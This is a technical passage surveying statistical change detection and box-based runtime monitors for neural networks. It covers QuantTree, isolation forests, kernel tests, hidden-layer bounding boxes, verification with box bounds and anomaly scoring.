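In *Nonparametric and Online Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams Using QuantTree*, Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi (2023) update the statistic after every input instead of waiting for a full batch. Their method, QT-EWMA, keeps a moving average of the share of inputs in each cell. After each input, it multiplies every average by $1-\lambda$, then adds $\lambda$ to the average for the cell containing that input. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the setting used in later experiments, an input loses half its weight after about 14 more inputs.

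The engineer chooses how many ordinary inputs QT-EWMA should process on average before a false alarm, and again finds the thresholds by simulation. If this average is 1,000, each new input has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, so the chance of a false alarm within 300 inputs is 26%. Unlike the betting monitors, QT-EWMA will eventually raise a false alarm on an endless stream.

Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues (2024), in *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams*, did the same with Kernel QuantTree. Averaged over five real data sets with 5 to 28 features, the weighted version had half the detection delay of QT-EWMA. But with 48 or 50 features, 4,096 training samples were too few to estimate the correlations, and both kernel versions failed to keep false alarms near their targets. They also failed in tests with four features and only 128 or 256 training samples, while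 QT-EWMA stayed close to its targets, so the simpler boxes are a safer choice when data is scarce.

### Isolation forests

The partitions above compare whole batches, whereas an isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, uses random boxes to score single inputs. Rabanser and colleagues list it among popular approaches to anomaly detection.

The algorithm takes a small random subset of the training data, typically 256 samples. It picks a random feature and cuts at a random value between the smallest and largest in the subset. It then cuts each part in the same way until every sample is alone in its box or the tree reaches a depth limit. An unusual sample is usually alone after a few cuts, because there is more empty space around it. If one block in the Californian housing data has 1,200 people per household and all others have between 0 and 6, a random cut on occupancy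 isolates that block 99.5% of the time.

To score a new input, the program follows it down each tree, typically 100 of them, and averages the number of cuts $h$, with an allowance for boxes that still held several samples at the depth limit. The score is

$$s = 2^{-h/c}$$

where $c$ is the average depth expected in a random tree, about 10.2 for 256 samples. An input that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes a single cut scores 0.93. There is no universal threshold, but the ranking argument used for the training range supplies one. If an engineer holds back 99 samples and rejects inputs that score higher than all of them, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% on average.

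Unlike a list of stored empty boxes, the forest gives a score everywhere in the input domain, but it doesn't measure distance outside the training range. All cuts lie within the range of the subset, so an occupancy of 5,000 follows the same path as one of 1,200 if the other features are equal. A range check can add that distance with little computation. The score is also harder to explain than a box because it averages over many trees with different cuts.

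### Tests without boxes

A kernel two-sample test assigns each pair of inputs a similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. The test statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity within the training data, plus the average within the batch, minus twice the average between the two. It is close to zero when there is no shift. A permutation test gives the p-value, as it does for nested boxes with several starting points.

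The kernel test needs no cells, so it can respond to a shift in any direction. But it compares pairs of samples, and 100,000 training samples form about five billion pairs. In *Failing Loudly*, a 2018 study of shifts in images, Rabanser and colleagues ran kernel tests only on batches of up to 1,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, the kernel test on raw pixels detected 55% of the simulated shifts, and separate tests on each pixel detected 54%. The best kernel test, which first compressed the images using a network with random weights, detected 61%. Separate tests on a trained classifier's output probabilities detected 70%. The study didn't include tree partitions, but its results suggest that for images, the choice of representation matters more than the choice of test.

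A classifier that distinguishes training inputs from operational ones, suggested earlier as a follow-up to an alarm, can also serve as the test. If it does better than chance on held-out data, there is a shift. In the same experiments, it detected 21% of shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000, because it had more data to learn from. It can use any pattern its network can represent, but it needs a new training run for every comparison.

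Two-sample tests that use every training sample also become slower as the training set grows. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by storing a few thresholds on an image classifier's confidence. For each threshold, they calculate a lower bound on the share of ordinary inputs that should exceed it, and they raise an alarm when the shares in a window of new inputs fall significantly below these bounds. On ImageNet photographs, this method was more powerful overall than the two-sample tests they compared it with, and took about 100,000 times less computing time. In effect, it counts inputs in intervals of one derived feature. It is fast because it stores a summary of the training data, as boxes do, and it gets its sensitivity from the classifier. The basic version looks only for a drop in confidence, so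 it can miss a shift that makes the network more confident.

A box partition is more useful for data sets with a few meaningful features, like Iris or the drone's. It can detect changes in the dependence between features and runs on modest hardware, and QuantTree's false-alarm rate holds even for small samples. With hundreds of features or raw pixels, it's better to use another test or apply the partition to a shorter representation.

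### Locating the change

A p-value from a kernel test gives no indication of which inputs have changed. With a kdq-tree, Dasu and colleagues can search for the affected region by comparing every box in the tree, including the large ones it later split, with everything outside that box. If a box holds $P$ of the $n$ training samples and $Q$ of the $m$ operational inputs, its score is

$$P\log_2\frac{P}{Q} + (n-P)\log_2\frac{n-P}{m-Q} - n\log_2\frac{n}{m}$$

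Suppose both windows have 1,000 items. A box whose count rises from 100 to 200 scores 53, while one whose count rises from 10 to 20 scores only 4.5, because a small count is more likely to double by chance. The box with the highest score might be "height between 0 and 100 feet and airspeed between 30 and 40 knots", which a pilot can investigate. Since the search picks the highest of many scores, its threshold should come from the highest scores in resampled data.

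The search can only find boxes that are in the tree. *Tree models for difference and change detection in a complex environment* (2012) instead grows a tree from both data sets together and looks for cuts that separate regions where the data sets differ. The tree is easy to read and can suggest causes, but growing it only by splitting would probably overfit, so some of the differences it found would be noise.

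Knowing exactly where a shift occurred isn't enough to identify its cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If more inputs fall in the box for low activity, subscribers may really be listening less, or some may have zeros filled in because a fault kept them from being matched to their listening records. Retraining may help in the first case, but a fault needs to be fixed.

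Leest and colleagues simulated both changed behaviour and faulty records, and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without new labels. They reweighted old labelled data to match the new inputs, which is the right correction for covariate shift. When behaviour had changed, the estimate's average error was 0.01, compared with 0.12 from assuming that performance hadn't changed. When the records were faulty, reweighting gave an error of 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. An engineer who finds a shifted box should therefore check how the data was recorded before deciding how the shift affects the model.

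## Boxes around a neural network's internal features

Raw pixels are poor features for a box. In a large collection of photographs, almost every pixel is black in some pictures and white in others, so its training range covers the whole scale. A box with these bounds contains almost every possible image, including random noise. Smaller boxes don't help much, because moving a handwritten digit slightly changes many pixel values without changing which digit it is.

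A classification network computes features that suit boxes better. Each of its layers turns a list of numbers into another list, and the last layer outputs a score for each class. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the values in a layer close to the output are similar for inputs of the same class and differ between classes. Such a layer is also much smaller than the image. One of their networks reduces the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to 40 values in its last hidden layer.

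Networks are often confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, so monitoring their confidence can miss such inputs, although it would be even simpler. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned one of the digits a probability of at least 0.95.

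*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an earlier monitor of hidden layers. It records which neurons are switched on for each training sample and warns about any combination that never occurred. The monitor ignores how large the values are, and storing the combinations can take a lot of memory. Henzinger and colleagues used up 8 GB when they tried it on a layer with 84 neurons. A box for the same layer takes only 168 numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each neuron.

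### Building the boxes

The 2019 construction starts from a trained network and labelled training data:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the values in the chosen layer. Leave out any samples that the network misclassifies.
2. Divide the recorded values of each class into clusters. The program uses k-means, which groups points around a given number of centres. It keeps adding clusters until one more would reduce the total squared distance to the centres by less than a set fraction, $\tau$.
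3. Draw the smallest box that holds each cluster.

In operation, the network first predicts a class. The monitor accepts the prediction if the values in the chosen layer lie in at least one of that class's boxes. Otherwise it rejects the prediction, even if the values lie in another class's box.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and a hidden layer of two neurons. Four training samples of the first class give the hidden values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With one cluster per class, that class's box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The five samples of the second class give (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so its box runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second.

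For all nine samples, the hidden values fit the formulas

$$v_1 = \max(0,\; 0.8x_2 - 0.2x_1), \qquad v_2 = 0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs. If the formulas also hold for other inputs, they show how boxes on internal features differ from a range check on the inputs. The input (0.3, 0.3) is within the training range, but its hidden values are (0.18, 0.27). These lie in neither box, so the monitor rejects the input whatever class the network predicts. The input (1, 0) is outside the training range on both features, but it gives the hidden values (0, 0.30), exactly like the training sample (0.8, 0.1). The rest of the network can't distinguish the two, and neither can the monitor.

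### What follows from the construction

The monitor never rejects a sample used to build the boxes, provided the network stays the same. It may reject the misclassified samples left out in the first step.

If the clusters stay the same, more data can only enlarge the boxes, so the monitor accepts at least as much as before. It may accept less in some places if the engineer runs the clustering again. For example, new samples at both ends of a long cluster may cause k-means to split it in two, leaving a gap between the new boxes that the old box covered.

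Henzinger and colleagues say that the boxes have converged when no further input of a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so a rejection proves that the input doesn't belong to the predicted class. But a finite sample can't establish convergence, since the next input may always exceed a bound. Before convergence, a rejection proves only that the feature values lie outside the boxes. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* describes its warnings as always genuine in a similar sense, because the pattern is new even if the prediction is right.

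The ranking argument for the training range gives a rough idea of how far the boxes are from convergence. With one box per class, 40 neurons and 6,000 samples, the probability that an ordinary input falls outside is at most $80/6001$, or 1.3%. With 84 neurons and 912 samples, the average number per class in a collection of German traffic signs, the limit is 18%. Using more clusters usually raises these rates because each cluster has its own bounds.

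The argument also requires new inputs to behave like the samples in the boxes, but the network was fitted to those samples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the 2019 networks classified 99% of training images correctly but only 71 to 95% of test images. The hidden values of new images may therefore spread more widely than those of the training images. It is safer to measure the false-alarm rate on images the network has not seen.

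An input inside a box may still be unfamiliar, because the box includes corners where no training sample lies. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another detector in parallel to catch such inputs.

### The first experiments

To simulate unfamiliar inputs, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and tested them on all of the classes. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (the pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and varied the number of training classes from two upwards. For comparison, they also tested a confidence threshold, which rejected predictions whose probability was below 0.9 or 0.99. It did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. The threshold is itself a box monitor, because it amounts to a box on the output layer that limits only the predicted class's probability.

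One variant expanded the boxes to include the known classes' test images. The false alarms disappeared, which was inevitable because the monitor was then tested on the same images. Detection of unfamiliar images hardly changed, which is more informative because the larger boxes could have contained many more of them.

The traffic sign data had too few samples per class for the boxes to come close to converging, so the researchers used fewer clusters and enlarged each box by 10%. On MNIST with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms on the test images.

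They also tried balls and octagons. Balls were too coarse because a ball has the same radius for every neuron, while the neurons' values vary over different ranges. Octagons, which are boxes with additional limits on each pair of neurons, fit the data more tightly. However, the number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons, and octagons took 121 seconds, compared with two for boxes. Boxes in four layers detected more than octagons in one layer and raised fewer false alarms. This comparison favours the boxes because they used information from three more layers, but it also shows that adding layers can improve precision with less computation than using a more complicated shape.

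Checking the boxes took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. The networks were small and the images easy, even by 2019 standards, so the results are mainly evidence that the idea can work.

### How many boxes to use

A single box per class may include a lot of empty space, while a separate box for every sample would reject almost every new input. The fraction $\tau$ controls this choice, but the 2019 paper gives no method for setting it. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, propose a measure of how much space the clusters' boxes cover.

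They first draw one large box around all $n$ samples of a class and divide each side into $n$ equal parts. The resulting grid is the box's resolution. Clustering coverage is the share of grid cells that the smaller boxes around the clusters touch. Their example has five samples in two clusters, the first with (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0), and the second with (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The large box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first axis and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second, and its grid has 25 cells. The first cluster's box touches four cells and the second's touches three, so clustering coverage is $7/25 = 0.28$.

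The two smaller boxes fill only 12.5% of the large box's area. The measure gives a higher figure because it counts partly covered cells in full. In a layer with many neurons, low coverage doesn't mean that the boxes fit tightly. A box that spans 90% of the range of each of 40 neurons fills only $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%, of the volume. The measure is more useful for comparing different values of $\tau$ in the same layer. Wu and colleagues found that coverage changes mostly in a middle range of $\tau$, and they suggest focusing the search there.

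They also draw boxes around the samples that the network misclassified. If an input's values lie only in a box of correct predictions, the monitor accepts it. If they also lie in a box of mistakes, the monitor labels the result uncertain. It rejects all other inputs. Many uncertain results mean either that the boxes are too large or that the network does not clearly separate correct from incorrect predictions in that layer.

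Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on MNIST, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and 12 values of $\tau$. The test set contained 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothes. The monitors rarely raised false alarms but often missed pictures of clothes, and smaller clusters often reduced the misses considerably. For some digits, changing $\tau$ made no difference. Few results were uncertain once the clusters were small, but the network had misclassified only 0.24% of the 60,000 training digits. About 14 mistakes per digit are too few to outline the regions where the network goes wrong.

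The best layer to monitor also varied. It was the output layer for MNIST and usually the fourth from last for Fashion-MNIST, and the researchers found no general rule for predicting it.

### Updating the monitor in operation

A fixed monitor keeps raising alarms about a new kind of object even after people have identified it many times. Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Into the unknown*, instead ask a person to label each input that raises an alarm and use the labels to update the monitor or the network.

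Their monitor needs to measure how far outside a box an input lies. If $c_i$ is the average value of neuron $i$ in a cluster and $r_i$ is the radius of the cluster's box for that neuron, the distance of an input with values $p_i$ is

$$d = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}$$

The monitor uses the nearest cluster of the predicted class and rejects the input if $d$ exceeds a threshold, initially 1. (Newer graded scores, such as the one in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), also build on boxes.)

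The distance is measured from the average, which may not be the middle of the box, so the monitor can lose its guarantee of accepting every training sample. In the two-neuron example, the first class has an average of 0.40 on the first neuron. If the radius is half the box's width, or 0.11, the training sample with a value of 0.52 has a distance of $0.12/0.11 \approx 1.09$, and the monitor would reject it.

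What happens after a rejection depends on the label:

- If the prediction was right, the alarm was false. When fewer than 90% of alarms are correct, the program recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class.
- If the prediction was wrong, the program saves the labelled input. Once a new class has enough samples, by default 5% of the average number per class in the original data, the program retrains the last part of the network to recognise it and adds the class to the monitor. It also retrains the network if its accuracy drops too far.

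The threshold moves only part of the way towards the rejected input if the class already has many labelled samples. Suppose the threshold is 1, the rejected input's distance is 1.4, and the class has twice as many samples as a new class needs. The new threshold is then $1 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.2$.

An earlier version of the work, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, compares this monitor with fixed alternatives. The networks initially knew about half the classes in each data set, and all monitors had the same limit on the number of labels they could request. The table gives the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over five runs:

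| Data set | Updated distance monitor | Plain boxes | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Digits and letters (EMNIST) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Plain boxes did worse than the confidence threshold on three of the five data sets. Random alarms on MNIST were correct 48% of the time, so 60% is not much of an improvement. These figures don't include unfamiliar inputs that the monitors accepted, and a monitor that raises few alarms can still have a high share of correct ones.

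The retrained networks were also less accurate than networks trained on all classes from the start. The difference was small for the traffic signs (0.87 against 0.88) but large for CIFAR-10 (0.54 against 0.79). The method also needs a lot of human labeling, up to 3,000 labels for MNIST and 11,280 for EMNIST. Lukina and colleagues assume that someone can supply the right label immediately, which they acknowledge isn't possible in some applications, such as medical imaging.

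Kueffner and colleagues add a way to improve detection without waiting for new classes. They retrain the network both to classify correctly and to keep each known class's values close to its cluster centres. This packs the known classes more tightly, so unfamiliar inputs are more likely to fall outside the boxes. They report significantly better detection with no loss of classification accuracy.

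### Object detectors and language models

An object detector finds and labels several objects in one image, so a monitor has to judge each object separately. In *BAM*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) do this for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. For each object found in the training images, they record 1,024 values from a late layer. They then cluster the values within each class, such as cars or pedestrians, and draw a box around each cluster. A class can have thousands of boxes. They enlarge the boxes until 95% of the familiar objects fall inside them.

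They trained detectors on two sets of driving images, KITTI and BDD100K, and tested the monitors on objects from three other collections. They compared BAM with VOS, which retrains the detector and models each class with a single normal distribution. Across three networks and the three test collections, BAM wrongly accepted 2% to 10% of unfamiliar objects with KITTI, while VOS accepted 2% to 19%. With BDD100K, the ranges were 9% to 48% for BAM and 21% to 54% for VOS. BAM did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but in its worst result with BDD100K it still accepted nearly half of the unfamiliar objects.

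The boxes added 0.3 milliseconds to the detector's running time of 40.8 milliseconds on KITTI, and 9 milliseconds to its 85.4 on BDD100K, where cars alone had 7,000 boxes.

A monitor that accepts 95% of familiar objects rejects one in 20. If a street scene contains ten cars and the errors are independent, the monitor raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of such scenes. It also can't catch objects that the detector misses completely, because there is no prediction to check. It makes sense to combine the monitor with other checks, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) does for a runway detector.

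In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to a language model fine-tuned to answer medical questions. They fine-tune it with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model, and draw boxes around the 32 values that one of these matrices produces for each question. Because a monitor should reject questions about law but accept a reworded medical question, they also train the model to give similar values to a question and its paraphrase.

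With boxes set to accept 95% of medical questions, the monitor rejected 3% of paraphrased medical questions, 55% of anatomy questions, 91% of nutrition questions and 95% of law questions. A detector that used a single ellipsoid rejected 7%, 25%, 35% and 96% of the same groups. The improvement came from combining boxes with the extra training on paraphrases. Without that training, at a setting where the boxes rejected 9% of the paraphrases, they rejected only 22% of the anatomy questions, while the ellipsoid rejected 6% of the paraphrases and 24% of the anatomy questions. The experiment used a very small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and only 100 questions per subject.

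### Proving that an output cannot occur

Box monitors for internal features also originated independently in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system can't do something. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove properties of an Audi network that takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to. One such property is that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

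A proof that covers every possible image is rarely useful. The network has too many neurons to analyse, and the search for a counterexample always finds an image that could never occur on a road. Cheng and colleagues therefore start the proof at a late layer. They record each neuron's smallest and largest values there over the training data, and consider only points within these bounds.

Let $f(x)$ be the values in the chosen layer for input $x$, let $g$ be the rest of the network, and let $R$ be the set of forbidden outputs. If $B$ is the box, the proof has to show that

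$$g(v) \notin R \quad \text{for every } v \in B$$

The network's output for an input $x$ is $g(f(x))$, so no input with $f(x)$ in $B$ can produce a forbidden output, even if the input is unlike anything in the training data. In operation, a monitor checks that $f(x)$ is in $B$ and raises an alarm if it isn't. If the engineer enlarges the box to reduce false alarms, the proof has to cover the larger box too.

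The guarantee covers only inputs inside the box, so the car needs a safe response to an alarm. It also doesn't limit how often alarms will occur, and it doesn't rule out outputs that are wrong but not forbidden.

A condition such as "the road bends to the right" weakens the guarantee further, because nobody can write it as a formula over pixels. Cheng and colleagues train a small additional network to recognise the condition from the values in the late layer. The proof covers only inputs that this network classifies as right-hand bends. If the network fails to detect a bend in a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, the guarantee holds with probability $1-\gamma$ at best.

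They proved the property about steering to the far left, using data from one section of a German motorway. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends to the right, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason.

Plain boxes were often too coarse for a proof, as the two-neuron example shows. Suppose the rest of the network computes $v_1 - v_2$, and outputs above 0.05 are forbidden. The four samples of the first class give $-0.15$, $-0.13$, $-0.08$ and $0.04$, all allowed. But the box also contains the point (0.52, 0.45), which gives 0.07, so the proof fails because of a corner where there is no sample. Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Here the largest difference $v_1 - v_2$ is 0.04. Adding that limit makes the proof succeed, and the monitor only has to check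 one more pair of bounds.

### What boxes on inputs do better

A pilot can dispute the statement that a drone's training data covers heights from 0 to 40 feet, but nobody can dispute in the same way that neuron 17 has values between −0.1 and 0.6. An engineer can look at the images that produce the neuron's most extreme values, but those images may have nothing obvious in common. An empty box on inputs can translate directly into a request for more landings in gusty weather, while a gap between feature boxes doesn't indicate what data to collect.

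Two networks can make identical predictions but have different bounds. Many networks use neurons that output their input sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If an engineer doubles the weights leading into such a neuron, along with its constant term, and halves the weights leading out, every prediction stays the same but the neuron's bounds double.

A late layer may also have discarded the information that makes an input unusual. When Cheng and colleagues tried to recognise traffic in neighbouring lanes from the late layers of the Audi network, the results were little better than chance. They explain that a network with a small output tends to discard information irrelevant to that output. A monitor on those layers would probably not detect a strange vehicle in the next lane. This may be acceptable if the vehicle doesn't affect the correct output, but not if the network has wrongly learned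 to ignore it.

Retraining changes the values in the hidden layers even if the training data stays the same. The engineer then has to rebuild the boxes, measure the false-alarm rate again and repeat any proof that relied on the old bounds. Boxes on the drone's height and airspeed remain valid until the training data changes.

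## Empty space inside feature boxes, and scores in place of yes or no

A box can fit its samples as tightly as possible and still be mostly empty. If two neurons' values always rise and fall together, the samples lie along a diagonal, and two corners of the box stay empty. The empty share grows quickly with the number of neurons. Suppose the samples fill a ball that touches every side of the box. With two neurons, the ball takes up 79% of the box. With ten, it takes up 0.25%, and with the 40 neurons that Henzinger and colleagues monitored for MNIST, it takes up a fraction of about $3 \times 10^{-21}$. A yes-or-no monitor accepts any input in the box, including inputs in the empty space.

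Clustering the samples before drawing the boxes removes much of this empty space. If samples lie on the diagonal of a unit square, ten equal boxes along it cover only a tenth of the square. For ten neurons that rise and fall together, ten boxes cover a billionth of the ten-dimensional unit cube.

### Corners without training data

A box with $d$ neurons has $2^d$ corners, or about a trillion for 40 neurons. MNIST's 60,000 training images can occupy at most one in 18 million of those trillion corners. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) looks for the empty corners furthest from any training sample, because the network has to extrapolate most there.

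Each neuron is assigned a small margin. An input is in a corner if every neuron's value is within its margin of either its lower or upper bound. A corner is supported if it contains at least one training sample, and unsupported otherwise.

In one of their examples, a box runs from 0 to 1 on the first neuron and from 2 to 3 on the second, with margins of 0.15. It contains the samples (0.1, 2.9), (0.3, 2.6), (0.6, 2.3), (0.8, 2.8) and (0.9, 2.1). The top-left and bottom-right corners are supported because they contain the first and last samples, respectively. The bottom-left and top-right corners contain no samples, so they are unsupported.

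To rank the unsupported corners, the program turns each neuron's value into a string of bits. With three bits, a value near the lower bound becomes 000, a value near the upper bound becomes 111, and values in the two equal intervals between these margins become 001 and 011. The number of bits that differ between two codes (the Hamming distance) is the number of steps between their intervals. In the example, the bottom-left corner has the code 000000, which differs from every sample's code by at least three bits. The top-right corner, 111111, differs by two bits from 011011, the code of (0.8, 2.8). If the engineer wants corners more than two bits from all samples, only the bottom-left one remains.

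The program never lists the corners one by one. It stores sets of strings in a binary decision diagram, a graph in which strings with common parts share the same branches. The search has four steps:

1. Store the codes of all training samples in one diagram.
2. Build a second diagram for all corners, by requiring each neuron's bits to be all 0 or all 1. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of bits, although the set has $2^d$ members.
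3. Enlarge the set of training codes by adding every string that differs from a member in one bit. Repeat this until the set covers the chosen distance.
4. Subtract the enlarged set from the set of corners.

If the monitor has several boxes, the program also discards corners that lie well inside another box. A decision diagram can still become very large. The earlier monitor, which used one, ran out of memory on 84 neurons, but Cheng and colleagues ran their search on layers of 40 and 84 neurons.

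They then took 1,000 unsupported corners for each network, picked ten random points in each corner, and fed them to the remaining layers. The MNIST network assigned a high probability to a single digit for points from many of the corners, although the corners were more than three bits from any training sample. The monitor would have accepted these predictions.

To correct this, Cheng and colleagues retrained only the layers after the monitored one, with a target probability of 1/10 for every digit at these points. The earlier layers didn't change, so the boxes remained valid. The average probability at the points fell to 1/10, while accuracy on the test digits went from 98.80% to 98.84%. A prediction with nearly equal probabilities can serve as a second warning. But the retraining used only a tiny share of the unsupported corners, and the network may still be overconfident in the others.

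It is also unclear whether real images ever reach such corners. Cheng and colleagues altered training images step by step to move their features towards a chosen corner and make the network misclassify them. The network classified one altered image of a 1 as a 4. With narrow margins, though, they often found it hard to produce an image whose features landed in the corner, and they couldn't prove that no such image exists.

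Corners are also only a small part of the empty space. With margins of 15% of the box's width, all the corners of a 40-neuron box together fill about $10^{-21}$ of its volume. An input that puts half the neurons near a bound and the other half in the middle can be just as far from the data, but the search doesn't cover such inputs.

### Boxes that are too tight

The opposite error is easy to make with small clusters. If a cluster has 100 samples and the layer has 40 independent neurons, a new input from the same cluster falls outside the box 55% of the time. Wu and colleagues call this a form of overfitting.

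Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two causes of false alarms. If the rejected input is just outside a box, the box is too tight and the engineer can enlarge it. If the input is far outside, the network has processed it in a way that never occurred in training, so the training data is probably insufficient.

The score for a rejected input is how much a box would have to grow to include it. For example, a box from 0.30 to 0.52 on one neuron has its centre at 0.41 and a half-width of 0.11. A value of 0.53 is 0.12 from the centre, so the box must grow by about 9%. With scores for a set of test inputs, an engineer can easily choose the smallest enlargement that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate.

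Enlarging a box can only lower the number of false alarms and raise the number of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses. With 84 neurons, a 10% enlargement in every dimension multiplies the box's volume by about 3,000. The number of unfamiliar inputs that pass won't necessarily grow by the same factor, because inputs aren't spread evenly over the volume. The engineer has to measure the effect on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which may differ from the ones that turn up in operation.

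Larger clusters have a similar effect. In Wu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, smaller clusters caused additional false alarms for most digits only when the clustering threshold $\tau$ fell below about 0.1, so an engineer can often reduce $\tau$ somewhat before false alarms increase. Wu and colleagues got better results by choosing $\tau$ separately for each digit, but they compared the settings on the same test images, so separate values could hardly do worse than a single shared one.

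### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

A yes-or-no check treats an input barely outside one bound the same as an input far outside all of them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the check with a score, which also makes it practical to use many more features and smaller clusters. The method works on a trained network without changing it.

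Most image networks contain convolutional layers, which slide a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid with one value for each position. Bounds on every value would be sensitive to where an object appears in the picture, and there would be a great many of them. The method therefore summarises each channel with three numbers:

- the share of positions with a value above zero
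- the smallest value
- the largest value

A layer with 512 channels on a 7-by-7 grid has 25,088 values, but its summaries need only 1,536. The method also uses the values of the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores. It divides each layer's list of smallest values by that list's norm (its length as a vector), and does the same with the list of largest values and with the penultimate layer's values. The bounds then apply to the pattern across channels instead of its overall strength, so the bounds can't detect a shift that scales all the values equally.

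Clustering works poorly with thousands of features, so the method clusters the images of each class using only their shares of positive values, then draws the boxes in all the features. To compare two images, it adds up the differences between their shares. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that would together have the smallest distance between their farthest members. This rule, called complete linkage, avoids long, thin clusters, whose boxes would contain a lot of empty space.

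For networks without convolutional layers, the method clusters images by which neurons they turn on. If each neuron outputs either zero or its input sum, the network is linear for inputs with the same on-off pattern. A box on the neurons' input sums therefore corresponds to one flat-sided region of the input domain when each sum keeps the same sign throughout the box. If $b$ of the sums can be positive or negative, the box can correspond to as many as $2^b$ such regions, some of them without any training sample. Clustering images with similar patterns keeps $b$ small.

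The number of clusters in a class is the square root of its number of images, rounded down. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images per class, so each class has 22 clusters of about 23 images. An ordinary input would fall outside each feature's bounds about 8% of the time. With 1,000 features, it would fall outside the bounds of about 83 on average, and a yes-or-no check would reject nearly every input. A score avoids this problem because an unfamiliar input can still fall outside many more bounds than an ordinary one.

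### The two scores

Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the value of feature $i$ for an input $x$, and let $L_{c,i}$ and $U_{c,i}$ be the bounds of cluster $c$. The first score is the number of features outside their bounds, for whichever cluster of class $k$ gives the smallest number:

$$\text{count}(x,k) = \min_{c \in C_k} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big(\phi_i(x) \notin [L_{c,i},\,U_{c,i}]\big)$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of clusters in class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second score adds up how far each feature lies outside its bounds:

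$$\text{distance}(x,k) = \min_{c \in C_k} \sum_i \max\big(L_{c,i}-\phi_i(x),\; \phi_i(x)-U_{c,i},\; 0\big)$$

The simplest version calculates one of these scores for the class that the network predicts. If the network is unsure of the class, this choice is fragile, so another version averages over all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities $p_k(x)$:

$$\text{average score}(x) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\text{score}(x,k)$$

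Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs, and three features for a new image have the values (0.55, 0.45, 0.70). The training data has two clusters of cats and one of dogs:

| Cluster | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Features outside | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 2 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Cat B | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
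| Dog | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.60 |

The count for cats is 1, from cluster B, but the distance is 0.10, from cluster A, so the closest cluster can depend on which score is used. If the network gives cats a probability of 0.6 and dogs 0.4, the average count is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3 = 1.8$, and the average distance is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.30$. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the averages would be 1.1 and 0.125. Uncertainty about the class raises both averages here because the image fits the dog cluster badly.

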